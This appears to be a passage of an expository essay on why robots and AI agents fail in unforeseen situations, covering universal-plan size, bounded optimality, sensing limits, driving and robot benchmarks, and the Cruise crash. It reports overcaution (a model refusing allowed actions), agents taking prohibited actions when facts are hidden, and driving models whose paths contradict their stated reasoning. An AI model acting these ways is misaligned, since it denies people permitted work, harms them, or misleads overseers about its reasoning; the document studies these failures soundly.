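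In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that such a plan would be impossibly large. If a robot has *n* yes/no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, and 30 give about a billion.

A billion entries need not take up much room if a simple rule can generate them. "Stop if sensor 7 is on", for example, covers all billion situations in one line. Ginsberg therefore counted how many plans a small circuit could represent. Take a robot that only has to decide whether to act. Either answer is possible in each of the 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans. Now take a circuit of *g* gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2*g* + 1 connections (two into each gate and one to the actuator) can start from any gate or sensor. To represent every plan, there must be at least as many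 circuits as plans:

*16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) ≥ 2^(2ⁿ)*.

For 30 sensors, this takes about 20 million gates, which fit easily on a modern chip, but for 60 it takes about ten quadrillion. Nearly all plans need almost that many, because there are far fewer small circuits than plans. Accepting slightly inaccurate actions would not help, since the calculation is already for plans that output only a yes or no.

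Ginsberg also doubted that a stored plan would contain the best response to the baby. A person who had replaced the same block twice might carry both blocks over together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right choice could depend on whose baby it was. He accepted that designers could plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, but argued that for the rest, an agent must either think again or remain limited by its designers' earlier decisions.

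### Chapman's and Schoppers's replies

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that real tasks have structure. Ginsberg's calculation is about arbitrary functions, and by the same reasoning no computer could process a photograph or a company's accounts. In one of Ginsberg's hard cases, a robot must stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can start in more than 362,880 arrangements. Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program that can copy any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. The circuit that made its decisions had 152 gates.

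Blockhead keeps a few markers on the scene. One marks the block it has to copy next, and another marks a loose block with the same letter. A third marker moves up from the loose block to the top of whatever is piled on it. If anything is there, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the loose block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up by one. Blockhead never records which blocks were in the way, so a vast number of arrangements reduce to a few cases. The markers also serve as memory, or "state", so Blockhead can respond differently to the same image depending on what it has already done, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan doesn't allow.

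Much of the work was done before the 152 gates received any input, though. Blockhead's visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator, so it never had to find them in an image. Chapman also knew the task in advance and could choose markers to suit it. He admitted that Pengi, a more ambitious program that he and Philip Agre had written to play a video game, could not recognize some kinds of new situation. Structure lets a small program handle a huge number of arrangements of familiar things, but only after someone has found that structure.

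In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers described stored reactions as a way to use more memory so that the robot can respond sooner. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he also rejected Ginsberg's assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. If one sensor shows that block A is on block B, another can't show that B has nothing on it. For *N* blocks there are roughly *N^N* situations, but Schoppers's plans grew only in proportion to *N*³ because their rules contained variables. A single rule, "if something is on the block you need, move it", replaced a separate rule for every pair of blocks. Going from 10 blocks to 20 raises the number of situations from ten billion to about 10²⁶ but makes the plan only about eight times as large.

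By then the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover all situations from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had originally objected to the first kind.

### A theorem about small, fast plans

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, asked whether a universal plan could be small, fast and complete. A plan is small if its size and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task, such as its square or cube. It is fast if the time it takes to choose each action is limited in the same way, and complete if the agent reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They proved that, for some simple kinds of task, no plan can be all three unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series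 of increasingly hard classes of problem, and most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning task. The puzzle is a list of statements such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to choose values for the letters that satisfy every statement. In the planning version, the agent's actions set each letter to true or false and then mark the satisfied statements. The agent can reach its goal only if the puzzle has a solution. Every puzzle with *n* letters is a different starting situation for the same agent, so one universal plan would have to solve them all. Reaching the goal never takes more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, so an agent that could choose each action quickly could also solve the whole puzzle quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that a small, fast method for all such puzzles would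 make the hierarchy collapse.

The difficulty disappears if the agent is allowed to be either slow or large. An enormous table can hold the right action for every situation, and the agent can find the entry it needs quickly by answering one yes/no question per fact. A small planning program can find the same action with little memory, but it may take an extremely long time.

The theorem shows that clever use of structure cannot always produce a small, fast plan. It also limits Ginsberg's alternative, because a small planning program that chose every action quickly would count as a small, fast universal plan. Thinking on the spot therefore helps with the hardest tasks only if the agent can take longer over them. The theorem does not show that driving or delivering towels is as hard as these puzzles. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that small, fast, complete plans exist for any task whose shortest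 solution is quick to find.

### The contingency explosion

*Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) revived the counting argument for modern AI. Its first example is a washing machine with one sensor for weight (light or heavy) and one for dirt (mild or dirty), which must handle four combinations of readings. With 20 such sensors it would have to handle 1,048,576, and conditions such as room temperature or detergent brand multiply the total again. Five sensors with five possible readings each, in surroundings that vary in five ways with five values each, give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations.

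Chapman's reply applies to most of this. A washing machine can set the amount of water by the laundry's weight and the length of the wash by how dirty it is, so two simple rules cover all four combinations. Haug and colleagues accept this for "disjunctive" designs, in which each sensor's effect is independent of the others. Twenty yes/no sensors then give only 40 readings to consider. They also concede that their count of possible images, about 10^28,854 for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, is inflated because nearly all of them are noise.

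They argue, however, that the number of combinations to test remains exponential, since the surroundings can still interact with everything else. The objection has some force, because a designer who assumes that weight and dirt have separate effects might be wrong about one combination, such as a heavy, dirty load in a cold room, and the designer's simple rules would not reveal the mistake.

But testers can use structure too. Twenty yes/no factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 760 combinations. If every failure depends on at most two factors, testers need to cover only those 760, and each test covers 190 of them. The number of combinations to cover grows very large again only if failures depend on many factors together. That depends on the particular machine, and testers can't determine it by counting sensors.

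### Why thinking on the spot also fails

The simplest reason is that the agent doesn't know enough. Suppose a hotel robot finds a strip of tape across a corridor where the floor has just been varnished. If nothing in its program or training connects tape with a closed corridor, it can't work out why it should turn back, however long it reasons.

An agent that knows a great deal has to decide which parts of its knowledge matter. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one version of this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. An agent that reasons in logic needs to know what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. If a robot keeps track of 200 facts and has 30 actions, its programmers might need up to 6,000 statements, nearly all of them about what stays the same, such as "pressing the lift button does not change the colour of the carpet". Logicians have since found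 more compact ways to express this. In Raymond Reiter's 1991 method, the programmer lists what can change each fact and the program assumes that nothing else does.

Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which Reiter's method doesn't solve. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to get its spare battery out of a room containing a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, and the robot works through the side effects of pulling the wagon out. It has just proved that this won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off, before the robot has moved the wagon. A later model tries to ignore irrelevant facts, but it has to go through thousands of them to decide that they are irrelevant.

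The qualification problem, also McCarthy's, is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. For example, turning the key won't start a car if the battery is flat, the tank is empty or a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe. The usual solution is to assume that an action will work unless there is evidence that it won't. This lets the agent act, but in an unforeseen situation it may not know what would count as evidence.

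Chapman avoided the frame problem by not keeping a detailed model of the world, since nearly everything in it would be irrelevant to the task. His program, Blockhead, looks at the world again instead. This works when looking is quick and the designer knows what the agent should look for.

### The best program for a given machine

Even an agent with the right knowledge may run out of time, so it would be unreasonable to demand the ideal action from every agent, however slow its processor. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four possible standards of rationality. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the best expected result, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this in a complicated environment, because choosing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started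 thinking. A chess program like this would pick the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

*Metalevel rationality* requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. The trouble is that choosing how to think also takes time, and may be harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore prefer *bounded optimality*, which judges the whole program. For a machine *M*, the best program is

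*l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)*, over all programs *l* that *M* can run.

Here *E* is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability, and *V* is the average value of the results when *M* runs the program in those environments.

In one of their examples, a machine has three procedures for making a decision. Procedure A takes two seconds and gives a result worth 0.2. B takes five seconds for 0.5, and C takes seven seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has. If it runs A, B and C in order, A finishes at two seconds and B at seven, but C never finishes. The average value is

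*0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25*,

because there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between two and seven seconds, and a 30% chance that it falls later. The same calculation shows what happens with a processor twice as fast.

| Program | Original processor | Processor twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.25 | 0.435 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Running only the most careful procedure is a mistake on the slower processor, but no alternative does better on the faster one. The best way to reason depends on the machine as well as the problem, so designers who upgrade a robot's computer may need to change its software to get the full benefit.

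Bounded optimality helps an investigator tell a slow machine from a poor program. If the best program the machine could run would still have failed, the agent needs a faster processor, which costs more and uses more power. But a single failure doesn't prove that the program was badly chosen, because the best program overall may handle a rare situation badly to save time in common ones. It is also the best only for the environments in *E*, which the designers had to list and assign probabilities to. The standard is therefore a good guide to using limited computing in situations the designers expected, but it offers no guarantee in others.

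### Large models in unusual driving situations

Large language models reduce the problem of missing knowledge because they contain many facts that no programmer would think to list. A model trained on text about potatoes in exhaust pipes may check for one. A trained model also blurs the old distinction between storing and thinking. It is a compact stored plan that covers far more situations than its training data did, and many models can also reason step by step before they act.

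Car developers have tried using reasoning to handle rare situations. They train vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce an explanation and a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip-maker NVIDIA, presents one trained to link each decision to something visible in the scene. Compared with a similar model that only predicted a path, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulated driving, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. In a real car, it responded in 99 milliseconds, during which a car going 30 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres.

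Other reasoning models are much slower. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a model tested in a driving simulator on scenarios such as roadworks, accidents and pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. It took 2.51 seconds to respond on a single graphics processor. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 34 metres in that time. Its developers had not tried to make the model faster, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast such a model could become. But because of such delays, good results in a simulator may not carry over to the road.

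In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested several models on unusual scenes from real roads. They spent two years recording 1,000 scenarios, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 kilometres an hour. Each model planned a path from the images and an instruction. The researchers scored the path against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres, and checked whether it matched the steering and speed changes in the model's written reasoning.

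| Model | Reasons in words | Average score | Scenarios where the path matched all the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 4.18 | 33% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 14% |

Models that reason got the best scores, although one of them, AutoVLA, did worse than two models that don't. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training for driving, beat two of the four specialised reasoning models. But a score between 3 and 5 corresponds to mistakes such as driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction, so none of the models handled these scenes well on average.

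Across all the reasoning models in the study, the planned path contradicted at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. This is a strict measure, and Alpamayo 2's paths matched 56% of its stated actions on average. In one case, a model's stated plan was to slow down and steer left because part of its lane was closed, but its path went straight on at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the stated actions were usually right, and a simple program that carried them out typically produced better driving than the model's own path.

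So some failures that look like missing reasoning happen after the model has reasoned correctly. A good path also need not come from the reasoning printed beside it. When Wagner and colleagues scrambled the written reasoning until it was nonsense, the planned paths changed surprisingly little. The better scores may therefore come more from the models' size and training data than from reasoning in words. NVIDIA's comparison with a path-only model is better evidence that the reasoning itself helps.

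*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' answers and their driving, using questions about cause and effect in real traffic scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no more likely to drive well. When given a hypothetical change to the scene, most either overreacted or kept to their original path.

### Large models in control of robots

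General-purpose models can also control robots, but how well they do depends heavily on what they have to do themselves. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models, mostly Anthropic's, a range of robot bodies and several ways to control them. When the models moved a robotic arm directly in a simulated kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. The models did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

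Speed was a large part of the problem. Keeping a legged robot upright requires about 83 decisions a second, but the models took between 2.5 and five seconds over each one, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model was thinking, during which time a real robot would have fallen over. An arm bolted to a bench can wait safely, so a model that is far too slow to control a legged robot may still have enough time to reason when controlling an arm.

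A fast trained controller with a slow reasoner above it is close to the compromise Ginsberg and Schoppers were moving towards. Chapman had predicted that combining a planner with a reactive system would give the worst of both. On average, adding a language model made the trained arm controller worse, though with the best models it performed almost as well as it did alone. The strongest models improved results on tasks the controller could not do alone, which is where extra reasoning should help, so Chapman was probably too pessimistic.

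Newer models have made rapid progress. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which models attempted ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and details, such as a new melody to play on a toy piano.

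OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and walking the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. Every model could do the walking task. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Working out a sum or a chess move was often easier for the models than carrying it out with the robot.

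Results on real robots are also improving. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models controlled a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose language models first and second on its robot index, above every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the best model now succeeds in at least four attempts out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

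### How new the test situations are

The new kitchen in the humanoid test is only mildly novel. The model is given the goal, has practised the task five times and meets familiar objects in new positions. Success shows that it can adapt what it has learned, which older robots often couldn't do, but not how it would respond if the dishwasher were leaking. The driving tests use stranger scenes, but researchers had to recognise each one as unusual and decide which manoeuvres were acceptable, so the tests measure how well a model handles rare cases that people can already describe.

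It is also hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Berman and colleagues therefore invented a game that none of the models had seen before, TwinFlipper, in which the player uses pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. On this game and a pendulum-balancing task, older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempts. The main exception was Claude Mythos Preview, whose first attempts at the pendulum task were often better. Most of the newer models' advantage came from learning more from their failures.

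That ability is useful to a robot that can drop a sock and pick it up again, but a car approaching a collapsed bridge gets only one attempt. More recent models may well do better the first time, but a test that allows practice can't establish this. Progress on average also doesn't guarantee progress in every kind of unfamiliar situation. When Berman and colleagues put invisible walls between a simulated four-legged robot and its goal, forcing it to find another way round, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%.

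## Limited sensing

A robot can find an invisible wall only by walking into it. Good reasoning may help it remember where that wall was, but won't help it detect the next one. Clean glass, fog and half-loaded web pages cause the same difficulty outside the laboratory.

### Sensing or reasoning?

An agent can lack the information it needs because of its sensors, or because it misinterprets what they deliver.

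| Shortfall | In a robot | In a software agent | Limit of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor for the relevant quantity | A hotel robot cannot detect that a lift is in fire service | A tool replies "request received" whether or not the change took effect | Sensing |
| Sensor blocked or out of range | A parked van hides a child from the camera | A search returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records | Sensing |
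| False reading | A laser scanner reports open space where there is a mirror | A saved copy of a web page shows yesterday's price | Sensing |
| Reading misinterpreted | The camera image includes a person's legs, but the program does not recognise them | The agent takes "queued" to mean "done" | Reasoning |

If the best possible program could have chosen an acceptable action from the same sensor readings, the agent lacked reasoning. Otherwise it lacked a sensor, as in the situations Wray and colleagues call "out of observation".

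Failures caused by false readings can come from limited sensing or from faulty software. If a robot has only a laser scanner, a mirror may produce a false reading that no program could correct. But if another sensor contradicts the false reading, as the second angle-of-attack sensor could have done on the 737 MAX, a better program might detect the error.

### When two situations look the same

Most sensors give the same reading in many different situations. In *Sensor lattices*, LaValle compares sensors by the set of states that could have produced each reading. A large set is often harmless. For example, a robot that can't tell a red carpet from a blue one can drive over both. Problems arise when two situations give the same reading but need different actions, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing.

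Suppose a delivery robot's camera shows a dark patch right across a narrow pavement. The patch may be a shadow or an open hole, which look the same in the image. Given that image, the probability of a hole is *q*. The robot should stop for a hole but drive over a shadow, because stopping would make the delivery too late.

A deterministic policy always responds to the same observation with the same action. If that action is driving on, the robot fails whenever there is a hole, which has probability *q*. If the action is stopping, it fails whenever there is only a shadow, which has probability 1 − *q*. An action that suits neither situation fails every time. So, whatever the policy,

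*P(failure) ≥ min(q, 1 − q)*.

If one such patch in 100 is a hole, no program can bring the failure rate below 1%. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the failure rate is then a weighted average of *q* and 1 − *q*, which cannot be lower than the smaller of them. If many situations look alike, the lowest possible failure rate is

*1 − maxₐ P(a is acceptable, given the observation)*,

so the best the agent can do is pick the action most likely to be acceptable.

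A policy that fails more often can be the better choice if its failures cost less. Suppose 1% of patches are holes, falling into one costs $5,000, and a needless stop costs $20. Driving on costs an average of 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 per patch, while stopping costs an average of 0.99 × $20 = $19.80. The robot should stop, even though 99 out of 100 stops will be needless.

### Three ways out

The bound assumes that no action suits both situations. If the pavement is wide enough, the robot can go round the patch, and it no longer matters whether there is a hole.

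Memory can also help. If the robot drove over the same spot ten minutes ago, the patch is probably a shadow. In effect, the robot's observation now includes everything it has sensed so far, and two situations that look the same now may have looked different earlier. But memories go out of date. *REBASE* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps after an update. Stored experience from before the update lowered their success rate by 10.1 percentage points compared with having none, whereas experience of the updated app raised it by 45.6. Many of the outdated steps still seemed to work, so the agents noticed the problem late.

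Finally, the robot can do something to find out more, such as switching on a lamp. Suppose the lamp test distinguishes holes from shadows correctly 95% of the time. A robot that follows the result will drive into a hole at 0.05% of patches and stop needlessly at 4.95%. This costs

*0.0005 × $5,000 + 0.0495 × $20 = $3.49*

per patch, instead of $19.80. The test is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $16.31 in time and electricity.

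### Partially observable decision processes

Researchers usually describe problems like this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The designers list the possible states of the world, actions, and observations. They specify how likely each action is to change one state into another, how likely each state is to produce each observation, and how good or bad each result is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

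Since the agent can't observe the state directly, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. Before the lamp test, the robot's belief in a hole is 1%. It rises to 16% if the test indicates a hole and drops to about 0.05% if it indicates a shadow. The belief contains everything useful in the agent's history, so the agent can choose the best action from the belief alone. An agent that chooses this way gathers information whenever the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks, without any special instruction.

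Computing the best policy can take impractically long when there are many states or steps, so engineers usually settle for an approximation. Another problem is that the belief covers only the states the designers listed. If the dark patch is wet cement and nobody listed wet cement, the robot will still divide its belief between holes and shadows.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) includes a small POMDP that needs hardly any sensing. Five squares lie in a row, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right end. The robot starts on any square except the lava, and stays put once it reaches the lava or the goal. Moving left once and then right twice gets it to the goal from every starting square. From the square next to the lava, it reaches the goal on the first move. From either square left of the goal, it is at the left end after one move,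 and the next two moves bring it to the goal.

In each of five time steps, the robot earns one point at the goal, nothing in the lava, and 0.1 points elsewhere. The fixed sequence of moves earns 3.425 points on average, and a robot that always knew its position would earn 4.1. The robot would therefore reach the goal even without a perfect sensor, though later than with one.

### What a set of sensors makes possible

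Jason O'Kane and Steven LaValle asked how little a robot needs to sense to work out where it is. In *Almost-Sensorless Localization* (2005), they gave it a map, a compass and a contact sensor, which detects when the robot hits a wall. The robot moves in one direction until it can go no further, then picks another. In a square room, for example, it can go north until it hits a wall, then east until it hits another. It is then in the north-east corner, wherever it started. O'Kane and LaValle proved that for any room with straight walls and no free-standing obstacles, there is a sequence of such moves that lets the robot work out its location.

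They also proved that the robot can't always do this if it has an angular odometer instead of a compass. An angular odometer measures how far the robot has turned since it started, but not which way it was facing at the start. In a square room, a robot starting near one corner can therefore get the same readings as one starting near the next corner and facing 90 degrees further round. The robot can't tell which corner is which, however long it explores or reasons.

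*On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots* (O'Kane and LaValle, 2006) turned such comparisons into a general method. It treats a robot as a collection of basic abilities to sense and move, and compares robots by what they can learn while carrying out a task. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (2020) explains that one robot dominates another if it can simulate the other. For example, a robot with a compass can work out how far it has turned, so it can simulate an angular odometer, but a robot with only an angular odometer can't find north.

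Often neither robot dominates the other. A camera and a microphone detect different things, so neither can replace the other in general, but one may be much better for a particular task. Majumdar and colleagues therefore calculate a limit for each sensor and task. They use two numbers: *r*, the best success rate a robot could achieve without looking at its sensor, and *I*, the amount of information the sensor provides about the state of the world. The highest possible success rate is then at most the largest *p* for which

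*p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ≤ I*.

The left-hand side measures how far *p* is from *r*. If the sensor provides no information, *I* is zero and *p* can't exceed *r*. Suppose two situations are equally likely and need different actions, so *r* is 0.5. A sensor that identifies the right situation 90% of the time provides 0.368 units of information, and the limit on *p* is exactly 90%. In more complicated problems, the true maximum may be lower than the limit.

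In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot had to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. Its sensor measured distances along several rays, with some errors. The researchers calculated, with 95% confidence, that no policy using five rays could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A small neural network using 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. A designer using the five-ray sensor could therefore stop trying to reach 86% with better software.

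The method can prove that a sensor is inadequate, but a high limit doesn't prove that the sensor is good enough. The method also needs an accurate model of the sensor's errors and of how often each situation occurs. Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute over Tesla's cameras as a motivation, but they don't calculate a limit for a car. Doing so would require extending the method to handle long sequences of decisions and continuous steering, and finding realistic probabilities for fog, glare and everything else that might hide a pedestrian.

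### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a technical investigation from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the published report.

The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 miles an hour. The Cruise car had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide. It lost track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her, and afterwards recognised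 her only intermittently.

The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. If the car had braked at once, it would have avoided her. Instead it sped up slightly for about half a second. It then detected something in the road and began to brake, but was still travelling at 18.6 miles an hour when its front bumper hit her. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

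The software classified the crash as a side impact. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over, a manoeuvre its designers regarded as a way to reduce risk. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a problem with the car's ability to drive and stopped it, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to drive on to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

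This was partly a sensing problem. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her just before and during the impact, which contributed to the wrong classification. But a wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. The software had also recorded a pedestrian in the next lane a few seconds earlier, and the car had just hit something the software could not identify. A better program could have inferred from this that a person might be under the car, so the decision to drive on was mainly a failure of reasoning.

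The car didn't need to know whether it had brushed against something or run over a person, because in either case it could stay still and wait for a remote operator, with only a short delay to traffic. Operators connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reluctant to let its cars wait because its cars had previously blocked streets and attracted heavy criticism.

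Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic". That may be fair for the moment when the Nissan hit her, but it is a weaker defence of what happened next, since Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so the car had what ISO calls an insufficiency. Cruise paid for the report and the published version has many redactions, but that gives little reason to doubt the parts that reflect badly on the car.

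### Missing information in software agents

A software agent depends on files, web pages and tool results in the same way. If a page changes after the agent loads it, the agent's copy is out of date. Truncated output hides everything after the cut-off. A missing file can be worse, because an agent that never receives the list of exceptions to a rule may conclude that there are none.

An ambiguous success message creates perceptual aliasing. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the bank replies "request accepted", which could mean that the payment has gone through or is lost in a queue. If the agent sends it again, it may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the payment may never go through. The agent can check the account to find out what happened. Or it can give the payment a reference number so that the bank ignores duplicates, which makes it safe to send again in either case.

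Failures like these often originate in the software between the agent and its data. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines 15 scientific databases and resources that agents can use. The researchers confirmed 91 cases in which a request appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading results without warning. They traced 52 of these to the databases' programming interfaces, 25 to the "wrappers" that connect the interfaces to the agent, and only a few to the agent's own interpretation. The researchers were looking for suspected problems, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary requests fail.

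Agents are much better at noticing failures that come with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models from 2025 or earlier on a series of tasks, deliberately introducing one fault into each. The agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. Asking them to check every result made no difference. Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to detect, because a price that is 20% too high can look normal.

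*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures what happens when an agent doesn't receive a fact it needs. It contains 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but the action is allowed in one and prohibited in the other. In one pair, the agent is asked to pay a bill of $42,800. The person who approved it may authorise up to $50,000 in one version and only $30,000 in the other. An agent that can't find out the limit can't tell the two versions apart, so it will be wrong in one of them whether it pays or refuses.

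The researchers tested ten models with all the facts visible, then with relevant facts hidden, and finally with the same facts hidden but an audit tool available to reveal them on request. The table gives results for five of the models. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of tasks in which each model carried out the prohibited action. The last shows how often it used the audit tool and then acted correctly in both versions.

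| Model | All facts visible | Facts hidden | Hidden, with audit tool | Checked, and right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.8% |

The rise from the first column to the second exaggerates the effect of hiding facts, because the researchers hid several combinations of facts in each task and counted the task as a failure if the model did the wrong thing in any of them. On average, GPT-6-Luna carried out the prohibited action in 7.9% of the combinations. Comparing the results with and without the audit tool is fairer, because both columns count several attempts. All ten models did better with the tool.

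The models that avoided prohibited actions weren't always the most useful. GPT-6-Luna often refused even when the action was allowed. Qwen3-14B usually went ahead without checking, but most of its unsafe actions also occurred when it had all the facts, so those were failures of reasoning. The experiment included only small, fast versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so larger ones may do better. Real agents face a harder problem because they rarely have a single tool that reveals everything they are missing.

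### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, the standard method gives more weight to the more precise one. With typical errors of *σ₁* and *σ₂*, the combined error is

*σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)*.

Two sensors that are each accurate to about 10 centimetres together give an estimate accurate to about 7. Combining a 10-centimetre sensor with a 30-centimetre one improves the result only to 9.5 centimetres. The less precise sensor is more valuable if it works in conditions where the other fails, such as fog.

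The formula also assumes that the sensors are as accurate as the designers think. In the second example, the more precise sensor gets 90% of the weight. If a reflection makes its reading wrong by a metre, the combined estimate will be wrong by 90 centimetres. Good fusion software has to detect when readings disagree by more than their usual errors would explain. Even then, it can't distinguish two situations that produce the same readings from every sensor. The software also has to use what the sensors detect, and Cruise's car failed to use the camera image of the woman's legs.

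### Looking again

When actions fail without warning, a single check can greatly raise an agent's success rate. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated household in which each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of failing silently. One policy's success rate fell to 33.6%, roughly what you would expect if each task needed three such actions (0.7³ ≈ 34%). When the policy included a check, its success rate returned to 100%, with fewer than two extra steps.

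*Experience Rot* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents whose experience of a tool was out of date. Of the 184 runs in which an agent used the tool in the old way and didn't read back the result, 183 failed. Of the 97 in which an agent made the same mistake but did read back the result, 94 succeeded. The agents chose whether to check, so those that did may have been more careful in other ways, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

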